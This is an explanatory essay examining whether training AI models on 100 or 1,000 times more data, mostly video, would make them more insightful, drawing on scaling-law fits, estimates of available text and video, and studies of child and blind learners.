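# Would far more multimodal data make AI systems more insightful, and how can that be tested?

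## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers train these models on very large collections of text, and increasingly on images, sound and video. A model that learns from more than one of these kinds of data is *multimodal*. It is a *native* multimodal model if it learned from them together from the start, rather than from text first and images later.

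The world holds far more video than writing, and some people expect that a model trained on 100 or 1,000 times as much data, most of it video, images and sound, would be 100 or 1,000 times better and would have insights that today's systems lack. This expectation combines a claim about quantity with a claim about insight, and each must be defined separately before evidence can count for or against it.

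### How a model learns from text and from pictures

The first and longest stage of training is *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data. A program first splits the text into *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. As the newsletter Construction Physics (2026) explains, one passage yields many exercises, because the model can predict the eleventh token from the first ten, then the twelfth from the first eleven. After each prediction, the training program compares it with the real continuation and adjusts the model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. Because nobody has to label the data, training sets could grow very large. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned from about 300 billion tokens. The biggest models now learn from tens of trillions, so training data has already grown roughly a hundredfold.

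*Loss* is the average error of these predictions:

loss = −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.30. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss, in this case 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both, but no model can reach a loss of zero on ordinary prose, because a writer could often have continued in several ways.

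*Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. It grows with the size of the model and the number of tokens, so training the same model on more data takes more compute. Researchers fit formulas called *scaling laws* that give the loss for a certain model size, amount of data or compute. *Reinforcement learning* comes after pretraining. In this stage, the model attempts tasks and is adjusted further based on a score for each attempt. This can also take a lot of compute, so an improvement in a model does not necessarily come from more pretraining data.

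Pictures must first be turned into tokens. For *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), Tong, Fan and colleagues at Meta and New York University trained models from scratch on text and video together. They shrank every image or video frame to 224 by 224 pixels. In the simplest version they tried, they cut the frame into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 tokens, each a list of the colour values in its square. (In their default version, a separate network, already trained, first turned the frame into more abstract numbers.) They took one frame from each second of video. At 256 tokens a frame, an hour of footage comes to 921,600 tokens, and about 37 years of footage would contain as many tokens as GPT-3's whole training set.

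Such counts depend heavily on the chosen frame rate and the size of the squares. With 24 frames a second and squares of 7 by 7 pixels, the same hour gives 96 times as many tokens, so someone could claim far more data without adding any footage.

The model also has a different training objective for images. Tong and colleagues add random noise to a frame, train the model to predict how to get back to the clean one, and score it by the squared distance between prediction and target. Video loss and text loss are therefore in different units, and a fall in one does not imply a fall in the other.

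### The claim at its strongest

Tong and colleagues give the best statement of the case for video in the same paper. They argue that text is "a lossy compression of reality" because people wrote down descriptions of the world and left out most of its physics, geometry and causality. A model that reads only text is therefore like Plato's prisoners, who knew objects by their shadows on a cave wall. They also argue that good text is finite and nearly exhausted, while the visible world supplies an endless signal.

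To predict the next second of a film in which a glass slides off a table, a model has to represent in some form that unsupported things fall and that glass breaks. A model trained on enough footage should learn many causes and effects that nobody thought worth writing down. It could then use them to make connections that a text-only model lacks the information to make.

Yann LeCun, one of the paper's authors and until 2025 Meta's chief AI scientist, had put part of the argument in a LinkedIn post of December 2023, which Business Today's *‘Humans get a lot smarter than that’* quotes at length. He held that video has more to teach than text because it is more redundant. This sounds backwards, but a learner that works by prediction can only pick up what is predictable. In pure noise there is nothing to find, whereas in video each moment constrains the next, and the constraints are the structure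 of the world. (The same redundancy means that much of each frame only repeats the one before.)

The argument is weakest where it moves from physical causality to insight in general. In AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), Martin Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of picking up a coffee mug, which involves geometry, hand motion and contact with the cup that predicting words does not supply. The case for video is strong for that kind of task, but much less clear for a question in number theory or pharmacology. Film of a chemist at work shows a hand and a pipette, while the hypothesis being tested is in the notebook. Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, describes pretraining text as "the whole world as projected by people onto text", which includes their thoughts. If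 people mostly wrote down what mattered, putting the world into text lost less than the cave allegory suggests, at least for the subjects in which one hopes for discoveries.

Tong and colleagues give the cave analogy and the exhaustion of text as reasons for their study. Their experiments tested something narrower, and video barely changed how well their models predicted text. ThePrint's *Meta, NYU study finds video, not text, is better at teaching AI* (2026) went further, presenting the study as a finding that the next significant leap in AI capability will come from video.

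### Who holds it, and who does not

The claim that AI systems would be more insightful with 100 or 1,000 times more multimodal data has no traceable author. People repeat it as speculation, and the researchers whose views come closest to it either claim something weaker or deny it.

Jiaming Song, chief scientist of the video company Luma, is among those who come closest to making this claim. In *Beyond Language* (Midha and Song, 2024), a July 2024 podcast episode from the investment firm a16z, he credits Luma's video generator, Dream Machine, with "emergent reasoning". An *emergent* ability is close to zero in smaller models and appears abruptly in larger ones. Song attributes the reasoning to the volume of training video, which he estimates is equal to hundreds of trillions of language tokens. That is around ten times what the biggest models learn from now. But the reasoning he describes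 appears in generated video, which is very different from producing new ideas in a field. He was also talking about his own company's product on an investor's podcast.

The essay most often cited for the power of scale is "The Scaling Hypothesis", which the pseudonymous writer Gwern published in 2020 after the release of GPT-3. In the passage that Construction Physics quotes, Gwern describes intelligence as simple units and learning algorithms "applied to diverse experiences at a (currently) unreachable scale". The passage doesn't limit experience to text, so it could include video. But the hypothesis predicts that networks will become more intelligent as model size, data and compute increase together, and it doesn't specify how much of the gain would come from any one of the three.

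LeCun's main point in the 2023 post was that animals become clever on *little* data, and that AI needs new designs that learn as efficiently. His position is often mistaken for the claim examined here. In the same post, he called more text, real or synthetic, a stopgap, and estimated that a two-year-old has already seen about thirty times the data used to train a language model. He has since left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs in Paris, which works on *world models*. AP reports that he uses the term for something that enables an AI agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions". Fei-Fei Li, founder of World Labs, uses it for models that learn the statistical structure of space and time.

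Under LeCun's definition, a thousandfold increase in ordinary web video would not by itself supply the data needed, because such video shows consequences but does not record the commands that produced them. Robot training data does record them, pairing camera images with joint movements, but Construction Physics notes that no large public stock of it exists.

Sutskever started from the same shortage of data but reached the opposite conclusion. In a speech at the NeurIPS conference on 13 December 2024, he said that pretraining in its current form would end (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever predicts major shift in AI development*, 2024). He explained that computing power keeps growing but data does not, because "we have but one internet" (transcribed in CEOInterviews, *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*). A year later, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he granted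 that 100 times the scale would make models different but did not believe it would transform everything. He thinks the ability to generalize is missing. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply. He found it plausible that evolution equips people in advance for sight and movement, but not for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. He therefore suspects that people have a better way of learning.

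*Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that three days after the interview, he wrote that current methods would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing. Many readers had taken the interview as an announcement that scaling was over. He has since kept to both points. In July 2026, when Nvidia invested in his company Safe Superintelligence, he said that its research concerns neglected aspects of how the human brain works. He has hardly given up on scale, since the same deal is to raise the company's computing power tenfold within a year, according to The Insider's Russian-language report on the investment (2026).

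Other doubters accept that video is plentiful but question whether it helps with anything except video. The hoped-for effect is *cross-modal transfer*, in which training on one kind of data, such as images, improves performance on another, such as reasoning in text. *The Future of Multimodal Does not Involve Text* (2026), an essay by a researcher in the field, claims that nobody has observed any such transfer and that adding vision to a language model often makes its text reasoning worse. The first claim is probably too strong, since Tong and colleagues found that video slightly improved text prediction on one collection of text, though it slightly worsened it on another. The essay attributes the problem to poor alignment between images and text. A caption such as "a dog playing in a park" leaves out the breed, the pose, the light and the grass, so it gives a model little help in connecting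 words with pixels. Video and sound align far better, because a slamming door is seen and heard at the same instant. The essay predicts that they will become the core of training within five to ten years, with text serving only as an interface.

Another objection, from the sceptic's case in *Will scaling work*, is that developers are short of data by a factor of 100,000 and that multimodal data would be a one-time gain. If so, even a real thousandfold increase would leave them short by a factor of 100.

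### Four meanings of "1,000 times better"

People who say that a model would be 1,000 times better may mean that it would have 1,000 times the data, that its loss would be 1,000 times lower, or that it would produce 1,000 times the useful output, such as working programs or correct proofs. They may also mean that it would improve as much as it would from 1,000 times the compute under the current training recipe, which is a common way to express the value of a new method.

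An example with invented numbers shows how much these measures can differ. A developer has a text model that learned from 10 trillion tokens, and adds video until the total is 1,000 times as large. (At 256 tokens a second, this takes about 1.2 million years of footage.) The loss on text falls from 2.30 to 2.25, or about 2 per cent. To reach 2.25 with text alone, the developer would have needed three times the original compute. The change also raises the model's accuracy on each step of a 100-step job from 95 to 97 per cent. Any mistake ruins the whole job, so the share of jobs the model finishes rises from 0.6 to 4.8 per cent, an eightfold increase.

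The loss cannot become 1,000 times lower. It would have to fall from 2.30 to 0.0023, which would mean the model was almost certain of every next word in anything people write. Useful output has the opposite problem, because it can rise without any improvement in the model. A company that runs 1,000 copies of a model instead of one may get 1,000 times as much work done, at the same quality.

### What counts as insight

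*Insight* here means producing a true and useful idea or connection that was neither in the training data nor an obvious step from it. It is the part of the claim that people care about most, and it is distinct from all four quantities.

A case from medicine shows how insight differs from knowledge, skill and fluency. In 1854, when most physicians blamed cholera on foul air, the London doctor John Snow linked a cluster of deaths to a water pump in Broad Street. Knowing that cholera spreads through water is *knowledge*. Mapping deaths accurately, street after street, is *skill*. A well-written page blaming cholera on foul air would show *fluency*, even though its claim is false. Snow's connection was an insight when he made it, but a model trained on any history of medicine would only be recalling it.

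Whether an answer is insightful therefore depends on what the model had already seen, so a tester has to know the training data, or at least its *cutoff*, the date after which nothing was included. Obviousness is even harder to judge, because experts disagree about it and many good ideas look obvious in hindsight.

Of the concepts related to insight, skill is the easiest to mistake for it, because both raise test scores. In November 2025, Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first. When Patel asked what the second student has, Sutskever could only call it the "it" factor. The comparison isn't based on any measurement, but it shows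 why a high score on familiar kinds of problems can't establish that a model has insight, because more data could keep improving models that resemble the first student without ever producing one that resembles the second.

A direct test would train two models that differ only in the amount of video in their training data, then count the new and true ideas each produces. Hardly anyone has run a test close to this. Experiments that vary the training data mostly measure loss or scores on questions with known answers, while tests of insight use finished models whose training data only the company that built them can change.

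## How much unused data exists and how much of it is new information

If the biggest models now learn from about 30 trillion tokens, a corpus 100 times as large would hold 3 quadrillion tokens (a quadrillion is 1,000 trillion), and one 1,000 times as large would hold 30 quadrillion. Whether the world contains that much depends on which data we count and how we turn video into tokens.

### Text

The research institute Epoch AI has made the most detailed estimate of how much text exists. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) looked up how many results Google reported for words whose frequency on the web they knew, and estimated from this that Google's index covers about 250 billion pages. An average page has around 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about four bytes, so the index holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. Every factor in this calculation is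 uncertain, so the team simulated the uncertainty and got a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of this text is of little use for training. Villalobos and colleagues concluded from other researchers' filtering experiments that, once duplicates are removed, developers could use between 10 and 40 per cent of it without losing much performance. At the median, that leaves about 50 to 200 trillion tokens. Developers can also train on the same text several times, though the model learns less from each further pass. The team allowed for repetition to increase the effective amount of data by up to a factor of five. They estimated the resulting "effective" stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This is ten times the size of a 30-trillion-token corpus, but a good part of the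 increase comes from training on the same text more than once.

In 2022, Epoch counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected developers to run out by 2024. It had assumed that half of all good text had to come from books, scientific papers and similar sources, but later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages work at least as well. Epoch now forecasts that developers will have used the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032. If its count is anywhere near right, Elon Musk spoke too soon when he said, as TRT World reports, that AI training has already "exhausted basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge".

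Private text would add more. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people have written about 3,100 trillion tokens online in total, including social media posts that search engines cannot see. Messaging is on a similar scale. Meta's apps alone carried 100 billion messages a day in 2020, or about 165 trillion tokens a year. A developer who could obtain all 3,100 trillion tokens would have about 100 times as much text as a current corpus contains. A thousandfold increase would have to come from data other than human text.

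### Video, images and sound

The largest open collection of video appeared in August 2026. *LAION-BVD* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, 2026) describes 80 million videos from YouTube, Vimeo and Dailymotion, gathered with the German non-profit LAION. LAION's *Open Research Dataset* page gave the total as 10 million hours, but the current version of the paper gives 13.5 million, which fits the reported average length of 10.1 minutes per video. InternVid, the largest earlier collection in the paper's comparison, has about 760,000 hours.

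At one frame per second and 256 tokens per frame, 10 million hours of video yield about 9 trillion tokens, and 13.5 million hours yield about 12 trillion. Either amount is less than half the size of a current text corpus. A corpus of 30 quadrillion tokens would need about 33 billion hours.

YouTube has far less than that. The research firm Omdia counted 29 billion videos on the site at the end of 2025, with a total running time of 280,000 years, according to Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026). This is about 2.45 billion hours, so the thousandfold corpus would be 13 times the size of YouTube. Two other figures suggest that Omdia's count is of the right order of magnitude. YouTube has said that users upload more than 500 hours every minute, which adds up to 2.6 billion hours in ten years. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main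 Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023) estimated that the site probably had more than 13 billion public videos, using data from about a year before publication. The number may well have doubled since, given the spread of short clips.

The table applies five methods of counting to the same footage.

| Method of counting | Tokens per hour | LAION-BVD, 13.5 million hours | YouTube, 2.45 billion hours | YouTube as a multiple of 30 trillion |
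|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech only, 160 words a minute without a pause | 12,000 | 0.16 trillion | 29 trillion | 1 |
| 30 tokens a second (Villalobos and colleagues) | 108,000 | 1.5 trillion | 265 trillion | 9 |
| 1 frame a second, 256 tokens a frame | 921,600 | 12 trillion | 2,260 trillion | 75 |
| 24 frames a second, 256 tokens a frame | 22 million | 300 trillion | 54,000 trillion | 1,800 |
| 24 frames a second, 1,024 tokens a frame | 88 million | 1,200 trillion | 217,000 trillion | 7,200 |

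Someone who wants to show that a thousandfold increase is available can therefore find it on YouTube by sampling 24 frames a second. Someone who wants to show the opposite can use Epoch's 30 tokens a second. That number is a compromise: one estimate holds that an image carries at least as much information as three tokens of text, while image models often use hundreds of tokens per image, and Villalobos and colleagues took the geometric mean. On this basis they put all the video on the web at 1,350 trillion tokens and concluded that images and video would not meaningfully postpone the shortage. (The inputs they state actually multiply to about 4,000 trillion. The larger figure would still fall well short of 30 quadrillion.)

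They scaled up from YouTube by assuming that its share of the world's video equals its share of internet traffic, 7 per cent. If that were true, Omdia's figure would imply 35 billion hours of video worldwide, just enough for the thousandfold corpus at one frame a second. The assumption is weak because traffic measures how much video people watch, not how much exists. A small catalogue of popular films can produce as much traffic as millions of home videos.

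The same method gives about 300 trillion tokens for photographs, but that includes every picture taken over ten years, most of which are on private phones. Companies have trained on smaller image collections. Hochlehnert and colleagues report that proprietary collections have reached at least 100 billion images with text. At 256 tokens per image, that would be about 26 trillion tokens.

New footage is much easier to make than new text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that if all 7 billion image sensors manufactured in 2020 recorded for a year, they would capture about 1,000 times the video now on the web. The supply of video therefore has no practical limit, but it is harder to establish what the extra footage would add to a model.

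### How much of a video is new

In information theory, data carries information only to the extent that you couldn't have predicted it from what came before. Video is highly predictable. Uncompressed high-definition video takes up about 149 megabytes a second at 24 frames a second. Streaming services typically compress it to around 5 megabits a second, about 240 times less, mostly by recording how each frame differs from its neighbours and by dropping detail that viewers don't notice. Most of the tokens gained by going from one frame a second to 24 therefore repeat what is already in the other frames.

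The LAION collection allows a cruder estimate. Hochlehnert and colleagues used a program to split part of it into clips wherever the picture changes sharply, and they estimate from the result that the 80 million videos contain about 1.8 billion clips. Keeping one frame from each clip, at 256 tokens per frame, would give 0.46 trillion tokens instead of 12 trillion. This figure shows how few distinct scenes the 13.5 million hours contain, but it understates what a model could learn because it leaves out all movement within a scene, and the movement shows the physics.

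Those scenes differ from the pictures that models have already been trained on. The same team compared 100,000 video frames with 100,000 images from ordinary web pages, using the Fréchet distance, which measures how much two collections differ in average content and variety. The distance was 33.9, compared with 0.16 between two random samples of web images. People post photographs of products and landmarks, while video frames often show half-turned heads and kitchen counters. So video contains something that existing image collections lack, but this comparison doesn't show whether the new content helps with reasoning.

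Speech may be the most valuable part for that purpose, since people explain things aloud that they never write down, but it is also the smallest part. Villalobos and colleagues note that the vast majority of the useful information in video may be in the spoken words. Even if someone talked nonstop in every YouTube video, the transcripts would total about 29 trillion tokens, roughly the size of a present-day text corpus. Much of this would be small talk and song lyrics, since the biggest categories in the LAION collection are "People & Blogs", with 22 per cent of the videos, and music, with 13 per cent.

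### What a four-year-old has seen

Yann LeCun's best-known argument for video compares a child with a language model. He has given it in several versions with very different numbers. In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he said that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, sets out where the 20 megabytes come from: two eyes, a million nerve fibres each, and 10 bytes a second per fibre. The calculation then runs as follows:

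- Child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes.
- Text: 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes ≈ 2 × 10¹³ bytes.
- Ratio: about 58, which LeCun rounded to 50.

At the RAISE Summit in Paris in 2026, he put both the text and the child's data at about 10¹⁴ bytes, so the child no longer has a lead, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. His estimate for the text is about five times his earlier one. His estimate for the child is about a tenth of his earlier one, which implies that the optic nerve carries a little under 2 megabytes a second.

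The lower rate is easier to defend. *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (Koch et al., 2006) estimates from recordings of guinea pig retinas that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second. For two eyes this comes to 2.5 megabytes a second, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes in 16,000 hours. The estimate for text is less certain. The Next Web's article puts all the text on the internet at 10¹⁴ bytes, but Epoch's 250 billion pages, at 7,000 bytes each, come to 1.75 × 10¹⁵ bytes. The 10¹⁴ figure is much closer to the size of one large model's training set.

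Counting tokens instead of bytes reverses the result. At one frame a second and 256 tokens a frame, 16,000 hours of a child's vision come to about 15 billion tokens, or one two-thousandth of a 30-trillion-token corpus. Both counts include repetition, such as the several gigabytes a baby receives while staring at the bars of a cot for an hour, so neither measures how much the child learned.

LeCun counts the repetition as an advantage, but at the same event he also explained that a system that tries to predict every pixel fails, because nobody can predict where each droplet from a falling bottle will land. His own design, JEPA, therefore predicts an abstract summary of the scene and discards the rest. If most of the bytes are noise that a good learner discards, the byte count is a poor measure of the child's advantage.

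Models are not short of hours of video either. YouTube's users upload 500 hours of video a minute, so in 32 minutes they upload as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake. LAION-BVD holds about 840 times that amount. This comparison is much stronger evidence for LeCun's wider point that children learn more efficiently than machines than for the idea that machines need more video.

Children also act on what they see. By dropping a cup, looking where it went and dropping it again, they learn what their own movements cause. In a 1963 experiment, Held and Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for some hours a day, when one kitten walked around a striped cylinder and the other rode in a small gondola that moved with it. Both saw nearly the same things. Afterwards, the kittens that had walked reached out for surfaces and avoided drops normally, but the passengers did so only after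 they had spent time moving freely. A model trained on recorded video is like the passengers, because it doesn't control the movements that change what it sees.

For language, *AI Learning Efficiency* assumes that a child hears a deliberately high 100 words a minute for twelve hours a day, which comes to 105 million words by the age of four. A corpus of 30 trillion tokens has about 24 trillion words, more than 200,000 times as many. Children clearly make up for this shortage somehow, possibly through sight, and two lines of research bear on how much sight contributes.

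### What people born blind know about sight

If seeing the world supplied knowledge that language cannot convey, people blind from birth should lack that knowledge. Marina Bedny, a cognitive neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, and her colleagues tested this in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye* (2019) by asking 25 people born blind and 22 sighted people how similar pairs of verbs are in meaning. Some of the verbs described ways of looking, such as "peek" and "stare", and others described ways of giving off light, such as "flash" and "glow". The two groups' judgements about these visual verbs were indistinguishable. Blind participants knew that a peek is briefer than a stare and that a flash is less steady than a glow.

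Results for appearance were more mixed. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny had people sort animals by size, shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted participants agreed substantially on everything except colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest to put into words, so if blind people had simply remembered descriptions, they should have done best on it. Their errors suggested that they had instead inferred appearance from the kind of animal, for instance that a bat must have the skin of a mammal.

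Kim and colleagues followed this up in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021). Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow, but they had the same understanding of why things have the colours they do. Both groups judged that two bananas probably share a colour, that two stop signs do too because their colour has a purpose, and that two cars may well differ.

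For the claim about video, this suggests that much of what sight teaches overlaps with what language already conveys. The things blind people did not learn were mostly individual facts, which hardly explain why one thinker has an insight that another does not. However, blind people also touch objects, hear them fall and move among them, so their success without sight doesn't show that a learner could manage with text alone.

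### Learning from as little data as a child

Researchers can also train a model on about as much data as a child gets and test whether adding pictures helps. The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition, limits entrants to 100 million words. Its 2024 edition added an image-and-text track, with a corpus in which about half the words came with images. Of the 31 submissions across all tracks, none in the image-and-text track outperformed the organizers' baseline models, though text-only entrants did find better designs. This is weak evidence that pictures don't help, since it may only mean that few teams worked on the problem and none found a good method.

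In *Acquiring Linguistic Knowledge from Multimodal Input* (2023), Amariucai and Warstadt tested how much text images could replace in training a language model. They trained the same model design repeatedly, varying the amount of text and the number of images independently. Adding images did not harm the model's language, but it did not consistently improve it either. They had the resources for only a few training runs, so they could have missed a small benefit.

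*Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas, 2024) found that images helped models learn word meanings, but almost only when the models had very little text, and richer text sometimes cancelled the gain. If this pattern holds at larger scales, a model trained on 24 trillion words is far past the point where images help it learn word meanings. However, the study used tiny models and tested word meanings rather than reasoning.

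Vong, Wang, Orhan and Lake trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one Australian child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months (*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, 2024). The footage included about 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly from his parents. The network learned to give matching representations to a frame and the words spoken at that moment. In the test, it had to pick which of four pictures matched a word. It chose correctly 61.6 per cent of the time across 22 everyday categories, such as "ball" and "crib", where guessing would give 25 per cent. With pictures of 64 objects on plain backgrounds, which looked quite unlike the child's home, it was right about 35 per cent of the time.

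The result shows that a small fraction of one child's experience is enough for a general-purpose learner to connect common nouns with the things they name. It doesn't show that footage makes a model better at language, because the test can't be done without images. A later project, BabyView, collected several hundred hours of head-camera footage from multiple families. Models trained on it improved with more hours but did worse than models trained on curated collections, especially in vision. Current methods seem to learn less from everyday footage than from the same amount of selected material.

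### Who can use the data

Most of the data counted above is unavailable to most developers. Hochlehnert and colleagues rented 2,000 virtual servers and sent their requests through household internet connections, because commercial platforms can restrict bulk downloads. They tried to fetch 130 million videos and succeeded with about 60 per cent. LAION allows the collection to be used only for research and forbids commercial use. According to gen-ai.news' *LAION drops massive open video dataset with 10 million hours of footage* (2026), LAION seems to rely on a 2024 Hamburg court decision that German law permits the collection of copyrighted works for non-commercial research. A company that wants to sell a model could not use the same argument.

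Google is in a better position because it owns YouTube. Omdia analyst Daoud Jackson told the Cyprus Mail that YouTube is the main source of video training data for Google's Gemini models. He also said that the least-watched 99 per cent of videos account for 9 per cent of viewing time. A developer who trains on the whole site therefore trains mostly on videos that few people watch, perhaps for good reason.

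Owners of text have begun to sell permission for different uses separately. Lorica (2026), in *Something changed in how AI gets fed*, describes an academic publisher that lets AI products look things up in its books but does not allow training on them, and a trial system that quotes web crawlers a price. Private messages are harder to use. Villalobos and colleagues call training on them a grave violation of their writers' privacy, and note that competing companies hold them, so no single developer could assemble them all.

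Developers can also generate data. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, which is more than a current training corpus contains. Training on such text works well in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the answer. Elsewhere, repeatedly training models on model output can make their text uniform and unrealistic. Andrew Duncan of the Alan Turing Institute warned in TRT World of diminishing returns and of biased, uncreative results, which would be a serious defect in a system meant to produce new ideas.

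Some AI output unintentionally ends up in data that is assumed to be human-made. Lorica cites a Pew Research Center finding that more than a third of the web pages published since ChatGPT's launch show significant signs of AI authorship, and Omdia names AI among the causes of YouTube's growth. Later counts of text and video will therefore overstate how much people have added.

Simulation can supply physical experience in almost any quantity. OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube with the equivalent of 13,000 years of simulated experience, according to Construction Physics. But the data is only as good as the simulator, and simulators handle walking much better than soft objects. Human video needs heavy processing before a robot can learn from it. Lorica describes a team that turned about 1,900 hours of first-person footage into more than 18,000 hours in a robot's format, without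 filming anything new.

In *A Stargate for Data* (July 2026), OpenAI's Will Depue called for a data-collection effort on the scale of the industry's spending on computing. The title refers to Stargate, OpenAI's programme of giant data centres. Depue calls the internet a one-time subsidy and, like Epoch, estimates that it holds about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text. He estimates that AI companies already pay outside suppliers around $7 billion a year for data, and expects this to pass $100 billion by 2030. He proposes cataloguing what models lack, then licensing private archives, buying whole companies for their records, and campaigning to stop important firms from deleting theirs.

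Depue mostly wants the knowledge that people use at work but never publish, such as undocumented procedures, unusual cases and unrecorded judgement. Very little of it is video. He thinks models would be as good at accounting or legal advice as they are at programming if their training data covered those fields equally well. He cites no experiment to support this, and he concedes that a model may need hundreds of textbooks to learn what a person can learn from one. A reader replied under the essay that firms with valuable know-how have good reason to keep it from AI companies, and that developers should instead build models that learn on the job inside the firm. Depue does not count on better learning methods arriving in time, and he argues that even a perfectly efficient learner could not learn from information that nobody has recorded.

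## What scaling laws predict from a hundredfold or thousandfold increase in data

Researchers use scaling laws to estimate how far a model's loss would fall, and how much compute its training would take, if it learned from 1,000 times as much data as current models do. They fit these formulas to many small training runs and extrapolate to runs that nobody has done yet.

### The formula for text

The usual starting point is a study from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. The smallest had 70 million parameters and the largest 16 billion. They fitted this formula to the final losses:

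L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

More data shrinks only the last term. Since β is 0.28, ten times the data divides that term by 10^0.28, or 1.9, and 1,000 times the data divides it by 6.9.

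Hoffmann and colleagues used the formula to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so for the same compute, a larger model must train on less data. They concluded that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, and tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and was trained with the same compute on much less text.

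That advice, about 20 tokens per parameter, held up when *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in several ways. Developers now often exceed the ratio because a smaller model is cheaper to run once trained. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

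### A thousand times more text

Llama was trained on 15 trillion tokens. With the published constants, the data term in the loss is then 410.7/(1.5 × 10¹³)^0.28 = 0.084. With a thousand times as much data, or 15 quadrillion tokens, it would be 0.012. The loss would therefore fall by 0.072, and perplexity would fall by 6.9 per cent, because e^−0.072 is 0.931.

Even this small predicted gain is probably an overestimate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published chart and refitted the formula. The new fit gave β = 0.3658 and B = 2,085, and matched the points much better. Part of the discrepancy came from rounding, since the original team had found β = 0.2849 and printed 0.28. A member of that team confirmed that the rest came from a programming choice that made the fitting procedure stop too early. The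 same fault made the original error margins so narrow that justifying them would have required about 600,000 training runs.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives another fit, based on C4, a different collection of web text. The table applies each fit to a model whose size stays fixed as its training data grows from 15 trillion tokens.

| Fit | Fall in loss, 100 times the data | Fall in loss, 1,000 times the data | Fall in perplexity, 1,000 times the data | Fall in loss, unlimited data |
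|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 0.061 | 0.072 | 6.9% | 0.084 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.053 | 0.062 | 6.0% | 0.072 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.026 | 0.029 | 2.9% | 0.032 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.027 | 0.031 | 3.0% | 0.034 |

The re-fit cuts the predicted gain by more than half. In every row, most of the gain comes from the first hundredfold increase, and a thousandfold increase would achieve nearly as much as unlimited text. Little gain remains because training data has already grown so much. By the re-fitted formula, the growth from GPT-3's 300 billion tokens to 30 trillion lowered the data term by 0.108, while another hundredfold increase would lower it by 0.020.

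For a model the size of Llama 3 8B, making the model larger would lower the loss more than adding data would. In the re-fit, 0.173 of the loss comes from the model's limited size, over five times as much as comes from limited data. Making the model ten times larger would lower the loss by 0.096 and take ten times the compute. Training the original model on 1,000 times the text would lower the loss by 0.029 and take 1,000 times the compute.

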